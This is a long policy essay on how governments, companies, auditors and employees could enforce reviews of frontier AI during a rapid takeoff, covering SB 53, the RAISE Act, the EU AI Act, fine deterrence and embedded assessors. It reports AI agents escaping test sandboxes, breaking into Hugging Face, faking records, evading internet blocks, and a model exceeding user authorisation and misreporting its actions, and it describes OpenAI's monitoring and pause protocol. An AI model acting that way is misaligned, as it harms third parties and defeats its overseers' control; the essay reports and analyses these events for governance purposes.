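SB 53 also requires a large developer to explain how it manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of such risks. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public and set the maximum fine at $10 million.

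In the first section's example, the company started using model A in February, B in May and C in July. The state would learn about each model two or three months later, from summaries at the end of March, June and September. The office could then do very little. The law lets it pass incident reports to the federal government, but does not mention passing on the summaries.

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a fine, and the law's section on frontier models gives nobody the power to block a release or halt a training run. The attorney general might be able to seek a court order under the state's general law against unlawful business practices. But the order would probably require a developer only to publish a missing document or follow its framework, since SB 53 does not forbid building or releasing a dangerous model.

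In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, both on AI auditing. One requires the state to open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The other, SB 813, creates a voluntary framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). Neither law makes a developer hire an auditor. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports an analyst's view that the laws prepare for such a requirement. BSA, a software trade group, told MLex that California should build on the national and international standards still being developed instead of creating a separate system.

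Auditors on the register do have to follow independence rules, though legislators weakened one of them. Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while taking part in the audit.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act copies much of California's SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, enforcement starts in January 2027. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days. They also need the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report on internal use less often than every three months. That office cannot stop a project itself, but it can pass developers' summaries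 to other government bodies.

New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, releases or operates a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's name, offices, owners and contacts, and the company normally renews it every two years. The state learns who the developers are, which was already largely known, but not which models they have.

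New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger version in 2025. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general ask a court to enforce the ban. The amended act replaced that version before it took effect, and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, earlier drafts also included third-party audits, which the final law leaves out.

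Illinois has gone further on audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers will have to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of internal-use risks and, from 2028, have an independent audit every year, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). MLex calls the audit requirement the first of its kind in any state and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it.

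An annual audit could expose a company that ignores its own safety rules, but it is a poor substitute for a pre-launch review. Anthropic finished three models in four months of 2026. At that rate, one audit would cover about nine models, most of which the company would already have been using for months. Between audits, capability would grow about eightfold if it doubled every 120 days, and about 4,600-fold if it doubled every 30 days.

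Supporters of these laws usually see them as a way to learn. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policy, and that California still has to respond to the possibility of recursive self-improvement. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

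Learning this way takes years, as with drug regulation. In a takeoff lasting only months, the reports might give officials an accurate picture of a dangerous project before anyone has the power to act on it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing power in advance, the Commission could learn about a model before its training ends. It is less clear whether this duty applies to a model the company never intends to sell in Europe.

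Three articles, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, set out its main powers over these models:

- **Article 92** lets the Commission evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
- **Article 93** lets it require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw it from that market.
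- **Article 101** sets the fine at up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or ignoring a demand under Article 93, as well as for breaking the Act's other rules on these models.

These powers come closer to real enforcement than anything in the American state laws. Officials can examine a project from the inside, with experts they choose, instead of relying on the company's summary. But the Act sets no waiting period before release, so a developer can sell a model before officials evaluate it.

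The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, partly fills this gap. It asks developers to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models before putting them on the market. It makes exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Most large developers have signed the code, but Meta refused.

### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, has tested frontier models since 2023, sometimes before release, but only with the developers' agreement. It cannot demand access to a model, fine a company or delay a launch. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that make the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed them.

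California has a right to information about internal use, but it lacks a team of testers comparable to Britain's, which has no legal right to information or access. A government with both the right and the testers would be better able to find dangerous models, but it would still need a separate power to stop one.

China requires a check before many generative AI services launch publicly. Under its 2023 rules, providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after the government had approved it.

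This lets the state hold back a product, but Carvao notes that the Chinese system is closely tied to censorship and political control. A model could give acceptable answers about politics and still improve itself dangerously. The 2023 rules also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a Chinese company could use a model for its own research without registering it under them. The government has other ways to control a Chinese company, but they do not depend on this review.

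### How could a project avoid these rules before release?

The American laws have a gap for companies that sell very little. SB 53's duties on internal use apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, counting any companies that own them or that they own. A well-funded company could spend billions on chips and stay below that limit. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said then that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else first. A company with that plan might reach takeoff without ever having to send California a summary of the risks from internal use. Smaller frontier developers must still report critical incidents, but the fines in SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to large ones.

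Kwon and Casper found that the wording of SB 53 and the RAISE Act leaves the companies they cover a lot of discretion. Both laws require a framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of copies, the hours they run or how much of the research they do. Each developer also decides when it has changed a model enough to need new disclosures. A developer that improves a model slightly every day can call each change minor, even though together the changes amount to a new system.

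The states also have trouble checking what the companies send. They receive summaries, not the test results behind them. The laws prohibit false or misleading statements, which should discourage outright lies, but an honest company can still be wrong about its own model. Kwon and Casper point out that neither state has an independent way to find out.

New York's law applies only to models developed, released or operating at least partly in the state, so a company could avoid it for an internal model by running the model elsewhere and barring its New York staff from using it. California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. California could therefore have little power over a secret military project.

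The EU's legal position is less clear. Kwon and Casper argue that the AI Act probably covers most internal use of AI in Europe, because it applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use". Recital 97, an introductory note to the Act, then treats the model inside that system as if it were on the market. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption would cover commercial AI development.

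However, the same recital says the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes if these are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that research on its next model fits this description. The Commission could reply that the next model is a product and that the research is essential to it. If the work takes place entirely in the United States on a model that nobody in Europe uses, the company has an even stronger argument.

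Even for covered models, the Code of Practice calls for less information before market launch. Developers prepare a detailed report on each model for its launch. Until then, according to Kwon and Casper, officials mainly see a general description of the company's safety procedures. They can ask for more, but they would need to know there was something to ask about.

### What enforcement has there been?

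New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027, so California is the only one of the three states that could have imposed a fine in 2026. There is little sign of how strict it will be. MLex's September article on AI agents escaping control presents the two auditing laws as part of California's response and does not mention a fine. In November, Ziosi and her co-authors still described the state as making early choices about implementation. California's first yearly report on safety incidents is due in January 2027, but it will be anonymized, so it may not show how the state treated any particular company.

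The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how difficult SB 53 could be to apply. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack does not seem to fit any of them. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

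During a cybersecurity test, some transcripts from OpenAI's agents showed signs of techniques for faking records. A lawyer could argue that this was an incident because the test was not meant to provoke deception, or that it was not one because the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. Legislators made such disputes more likely by narrowing some of an earlier draft's categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

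Rapid self-improvement is not on the list of critical safety incidents, so a model that made AI research ten times as fast without hurting or deceiving anyone would not have caused one. In an essay quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Dario Amodei has proposed mandatory testing that would include automated AI research, but California has not adopted this.

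The Commission has had its enforcement powers over AI models for only four months, too short a time to judge them. Before fining a developer, it must share its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, the Commission opened investigations into Apple and Meta in March 2024 and fined both in April 2025. If a case about an AI model also took 13 months, and capability kept doubling every 120 days, the developer's best model would be nearly ten times as capable by the time of the fine.

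### Would a fine deter an early launch?

Suppose a developer has promised to complete an outside test before releasing a model, but thinks about releasing it a month early instead. If it cares only about money, a fine deters it when

p × F > G

where p is the chance of being fined, F is the size of the fine and G is the gain from breaking the rule.

If the developer earns $65 billion a year, or about $5.4 billion a month, and the early release is worth 10% of one month's revenue, then G is about $0.54 billion. The 10% is a guess, and the following table also assumes that every fine imposed is the maximum. Two of the fines in the table never took effect. One is from the original RAISE Act, and the other is from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have set fines at up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power, and 30% for later violations, according to Future of Privacy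 Forum's *California's SB 53*.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Compared with the gain | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | 0.2% | Even certainty is not enough |
| New York or Illinois, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | Even certainty is not enough |
| Original RAISE Act, later violation | $30 million | 5.5% | Even certainty is not enough |
| SB 1047, later violation, assuming $1 billion of computing power | $300 million | 55% | Even certainty is not enough |
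| EU, 3% of yearly turnover | $1.95 billion | 3.6 times | About 28% |

California would have to prove about 542 separate violations to cancel the gain. The EU fine could work, but a 28% chance is harder to reach than it may seem. Suppose the Commission has a 60% chance of discovering the violation, a 60% chance of then deciding to impose the full fine, and a 70% chance of defending the fine on appeal. The overall chance is only about 25%, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

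The EU fine also depends on the previous year's turnover, which favours companies that are growing quickly. If this developer's turnover had tripled in a year, the maximum fine would be about $0.65 billion, and the chance of paying it would have to exceed 83% to deter the early release. If turnover had grown more than 3.6 times, even a fine the developer was sure to pay would be less than the early release was worth.

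Real companies have other reasons to obey. A developer sued by California could lose customers, employees and investors, and the publicity might hurt it more than a million-dollar fine would. Many managers also follow the law without calculating whether breaking it would be profitable. Small fines may therefore be enough to make most companies submit their reports, but they are much less reliable when a company has a strong reason to rush.

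In a fast takeoff, a company could gain far more from breaking the rules than it would lose in fines. Suppose an early start on self-improvement raised its chance of gaining a lasting lead by one percentage point, and the lead was worth $1 trillion. The expected gain would be $10 billion, more than five times the maximum EU fine in the example. Increasing the fine would help only up to the amount the company could pay. A company that expected to become far more powerful than its competitors, and perhaps than its regulators, might not expect to pay at all.

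An order to stop is meant to remove the gain instead of charging the developer for it. If the developer really has to wait a month for the examiners, it does not get that extra month of sales or research, however valuable. Officials also don't have to estimate what the lead is worth. But the order has to arrive before the launch, and somebody has to make the company obey it.

The Commission's orders under Article 93 would have force against a product on sale in Europe. If a fifth of the developer's revenue came from the EU, losing that market would cost it about $1.1 billion a month, and the loss would exceed the maximum fine in less than two months. A company that used its model only for research in a Texas data centre would have no European sales of that model to lose. It might still fear a fine, but European officials could not switch off a model in Texas.

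## Can companies, auditors, suppliers or employees do the enforcing?

The company that runs a model in a Texas data centre can switch it off at any time, regardless of what officials in Brussels or Sacramento think. It knows that the project exists, holds the records and controls the chips. But it may be unwilling to reach an unwelcome conclusion about its own work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide whether to stop planned work.

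### How long did OpenAI take to notice the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills that should have kept them off the internet. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack. Hugging Face reported it on 16 July, but OpenAI, the one company that could have stopped the agents, found out only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

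The victim noticed first, but in a fast takeoff, a model that improves its successor on its developer's own computers has no outside victim to raise the alarm.

OpenAI then extended its monitoring to more of its models' activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI wants an alert within 30 minutes. If a serious security breach looks likely, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the work. The monitoring adds about 20% to the monitored models' computing use.

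The next escape came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff were about two hours late. Still, OpenAI learned about this escape in minutes, after taking a week to learn about an earlier one. An agent that is already outside could do a lot of damage in two and a half hours, though it would have little time to become more capable. Even a model whose capability doubled every seven days would improve by only about 1% in that time.

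In November California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit is the clearest sign so far that the state will take a frontier developer to court, though it came four months after the attack.

### What did the companies stop?

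On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on models it meant to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Earlier, after the attack, it had stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-capable tools in its research clusters, then let individual projects resume after checking them. No American law could have required these restrictions, which affected internal use as well as training. Help Net Security reports that the stricter security standards caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research".

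The second pause began on 25 September, five days after the agent reached the chatbot. OpenAI stopped other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no date for resuming, and that four days later it released another model that it rated "critical" for cybersecurity. Releasing a finished model is consistent with pausing training, but this shows how much depends on how the company defines a pause.

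OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model, in tests, went beyond what users had authorised and misreported its actions more often than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had improved in other ways, and Mint reports that part of the difficulty was a trade-off, because training a model to persist with hard tasks can also make it more willing to carry on without permission.

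According to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), OpenAI still expects to use the cancelled model's base for further reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series. This resembles the example in the first section, where a company cancels the sale of model C but keeps C. OpenAI protected its customers from a model it did not trust, but successors built on that model may inherit its faults.

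Anthropic wrote on 31 August 2026 that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its models had also broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Yet its Responsible Scaling Policy, the internal safety policy mentioned in the first section, no longer commits it to stop development if it lacks adequate safeguards. The version in force since 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

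The usual argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one will take the lead. That may be true, but the change means the commitment lapses in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. The August pause shows that a company may stop even when its policy doesn't require it to, but outsiders can't rely on voluntary pauses.

Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has crossed the thresholds in its own policy. Zvi reports that Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates appear in the first section, compared METR's findings with the policy and thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 5 November Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, promised a report within weeks on where the company stands. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)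 reproduces his statement.

### Why does competition weaken restraint?

A company that pauses falls further behind when progress is faster. If it stops for two weeks, an equally capable rival pulls about 8% ahead when capability doubles every 120 days, but becomes four times as capable when it doubles every 7 days. OpenAI and Anthropic made their pauses when progress was at roughly the slower rate. Their willingness to let a rival get 8% ahead is weak evidence that they would let one become four times as capable in the middle of a takeoff.

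The number of companies matters too, even if all of them are well-meaning. Imagine five developers, each of which would refuse to launch if it understood how dangerous a certain step was. Each has a 20% chance of badly underestimating the danger, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. The most optimistic company makes the decision for everyone, so good intentions across the industry offer little protection. In practice the companies would share some of their mistakes because they read the same research, so the true figure would be lower. But a company that refuses to launch also gives its rivals a commercial reason to decide that the danger is small.

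PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's slowdown in August with Meta's acceleration. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the slowdown, he also called for common safety standards, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. In September, while METR was inside Anthropic measuring how much the company had sped up, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed.

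OpenAI lost research time and a product, so the pauses were not empty gestures. If racing were the only motive, neither company would have stopped at all. But each pause followed an escape, a break-in or a finding about hacking, when continuing would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. EdexLive reports that Altman also gave faster progress in AI capabilities as a reason for the August pause, but that pause came after the Hugging Face attack, so it is hard to tell whether speed alone would have been enough. A takeoff that was going smoothly might produce no such incident, and managers would see it as strong business performance.

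### Who controls the outsiders?

On 12 September Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". These evaluators, the embedded assessors described in the section on verdicts, deal with the problem of a company judging itself, as long as the company does not control them.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic's hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may challenge these in public without revealing the redacted information.

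Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has three levels of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report on these terms.
- At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute.
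- The highest level adds employee-like access, which METR has.

Anthropic was less generous at first. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That concern is reasonable. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November assessment by arguing that helping rivals go faster would increase the risk METR was studying. But the details that would help a rival are often the ones a reader needs to check the verdict. Letting a government body read the full version would allow it to check the verdict without giving rivals those details.

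OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. It chose four organisations:

- **METR** will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed.
- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside the company for four months. They will assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether any model has tried to, and whether monitors would catch it.
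- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs. *thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators**, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), several researchers said the programme falls far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to staff. Apollo's people may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards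 for embedded assessment exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also approve individual assessors in many cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

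*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will also receive the full report.

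Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the terms bar it from publishing any results about such models. This is a serious problem for a fast takeoff, because the project would consist largely of internal models. If Transluce found something alarming in one, its findings would reach the board committee but not the public or most of the government.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is normal practice for software flaws, since early publication helps attackers. But a company that is improving its models quickly can also use the delay to move on to its next model.

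Assessors also face financial pressure. Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, directly for its work but expects nonprofits to use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the company they assess. An assessor that depends on its host for revenue has a reason to be lenient. A nonprofit is freer, but it has to find donors and can still lose its access if it annoys the company.

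### The White House Accord and Hassabis's standards body

Under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six companies accepted internal controls and outside auditors. The agreement encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", and OpenAI says its November programme helps meet that commitment. But the Accord is voluntary, and each company picks its own auditor. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported in October that nobody had settled how to fund the auditors, how much access they would get or whom they would report to. A company that ignored a bad audit would break no law, though it would break a promise to the president, which might greatly affect its government contracts.

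Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has a more ambitious plan. He would create a private standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the securities industry pays for and which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposes the following steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and updates them regularly. Any model that scores above a threshold counts as "frontier", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
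2. Developers voluntarily submit such models up to 30 days before release. The body tests them for dangerous skills, such as hacking, and for signs of deception.
3. Developers help to design the first tests. Later the body writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
4. Once the tests have proved effective, a model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

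Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Fortune (2026) calls the idea politically astute, since the Trump administration opposes licensing but might accept a body at arm's length from the government. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and several investors praised the idea. In July Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

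Two features of this plan suit a fast takeoff better than the federal bills do. A threshold based on benchmarks can catch a dangerous model that took little computing power to train. Hassabis also says that in a serious situation the body could go as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Competitors who agree among themselves to slow down may break antitrust law, so a supervised body could be a useful place to arrange a slowdown.

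However, the fourth step depends on the government. FINRA can discipline brokers because federal law makes most of them join it, and a broker it expels can't easily stay in business. An AI standards body would need similar backing from Congress. Without it, a developer could fail the tests and launch anyway. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* raises the question of why foreign companies would submit to American approval. The plan's only incentive is access to the American market, which has no effect on a company that keeps its model for research. Amodei prefers a federal agency that could block a release from the first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which compares the two plans.

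| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who controls publication? | Can the outsiders block a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR, from its own funds | METR, subject to redactions | No |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Still limited, at an early stage | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Transluce, but not for internal-only models | No |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Not settled | Not settled | No |
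| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Not specified | Not at first, but later for the US market |

### Could suppliers cut a project off?

A frontier developer that rents its computers depends on a few cloud companies. A cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, how much electricity they draw and how much data moves between them, and it can switch them off within minutes. It usually can't see what the customer is computing, because contracts and encryption protect the customer's data. So it might notice that a huge job had started without knowing whether the developer was training a successor model or answering users' questions.

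In September 2025 Microsoft cut an Israeli military unit off from some of its cloud and AI services, seven weeks after the Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft could have cut the unit off at any time, but it learned about this use from the Guardian's report.

Suppliers also have a financial reason not to enforce. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and rent it computing power, so cutting it off would reduce their sales and the value of their stakes. Google also competes with Anthropic, and if it shut down a rival's research on safety grounds, many people would suspect its motives. No cloud company could cut off Google, because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres.

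Nvidia has less control than a cloud company, because the chips it has sold keep working unless a law or treaty makes it build in a way to stop them. It can refuse future orders, but it would be turning away its best customers, and Huang opposes a slowdown. After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia brought more than 100 organisations into an alliance to write security standards for AI agents, Profile.ru reports. Such standards may prevent some break-ins, but they would not stop a project.

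Suppliers have been more effective as informants than as enforcers. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 that led to the government's order in June. Amazon did not have to cut off its customer, because the government made the decision and took the blame. A law requiring cloud companies to report very large training runs would use what they can see without asking them to judge whether a run is safe.

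### Would insurers refuse to cover it?

Insurers have sometimes made dangerous industries safer. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent inspectors to their customers' factories because they would have to pay if a boiler exploded. An AI insurer could insist on outside tests, or charge more to a developer that refused them.

But boilers exploded often enough for insurers to learn the causes, and insurers could afford each loss. A fast takeoff would happen once, and the damage could exceed everything the insurance industry owns. Insurers protect themselves by capping what they pay, which also limits their incentive to prevent larger losses. Suppose a policy pays at most $1 billion and the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year. The insurer expects to lose $10 million a year whether the catastrophe would cost $1 billion or $1 trillion. If it would cost $1 trillion, the expected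 harm is $10 billion a year, a thousand times as much as the insurer has reason to charge for.

The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. An insurer's refusal to cover a developer would stop a launch only if the developer needed insurance to operate, and a rich company can go without it unless the law requires it. Insurers may be more useful for ordinary accidents, such as agents damaging a customer's systems, which produce enough claims for them to learn from.

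### Investors, boards and employees

Investors can refuse to provide more money, which would slow a project that needs billions of dollars for chips. Most have little reason to refuse, because they would give up a share in what might become the most valuable company in history. They are more useful indirectly, because securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about serious risks. Anthropic admitted in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress.

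A board can do more, since it can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, under the company's 2025 agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If the committee had Transluce's full report, it would have access, an outside verdict and the power to halt a release. No other private body in this section has all three. But the committee depends on managers and assessors for information, and halting a release would not by itself end internal use of the model.

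OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not keep the company running without its staff.

That episode also shows how much power employees have when they act together, although they used it to protect the chief executive. Employees know about a project before anyone else, understand what the models can do, and are hard to replace. Amodei called for a slowdown after researchers had left Anthropic and warned publicly about the technology, so even a few departures may influence a company. But many employees own shares worth more than their salaries, and those who leave lose access to the evidence.

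Employees also take a risk when they speak up. In October OpenAI fired three employees who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that the company will search their phones. Such fear weakens embedded assessment, whatever the reason for the firings, because assessors learn much of what they need from staff. Von Arx told NPR that employees "tell you what you're missing".

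California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who runs experiments may have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. Outside assessors such as METR or Apollo are not on the list of people to whom an employee may report. Adding them would be a small change to the law and would give them a way to hear about a project that the company had left out of their scope.

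Employees' leverage also changes during a takeoff. While the company still needs people to choose experiments and check results, a walkout by a small team could stop most of the work, perhaps more easily than before, because each person directs many AI agents. Once the models can do the whole job, the company can carry on without the people who object. Employees who intend to refuse work or report concerns would have to do so before then, when the evidence of danger is still easy to dispute.

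## Can countries enforce a review on one another?

If employees or a court stopped a dangerous project in the United States, a developer in another country could carry on with a similar one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that a state that takes care on its own may weaken its industry and still face the same hazards from other states' systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

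A project may also belong to the government that is supposed to restrain it. If an intelligence agency started a self-improvement run, the national examiners would answer to the same leaders as the people running it. Foreign examiners would be more independent, but few governments would let them into a secret military project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government building artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at nearly all mental work, keep the option of switching to an international delay. It also recommends that the US government fund a separate project on how to verify such a delay, because rivals won't keep an agreement they can't check.

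### When does it pay to cheat?

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to submit their projects to a joint pre-launch review or proceed without it. The numbers below are invented and measure how much each state likes each outcome, with A's number first.

| | B submits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
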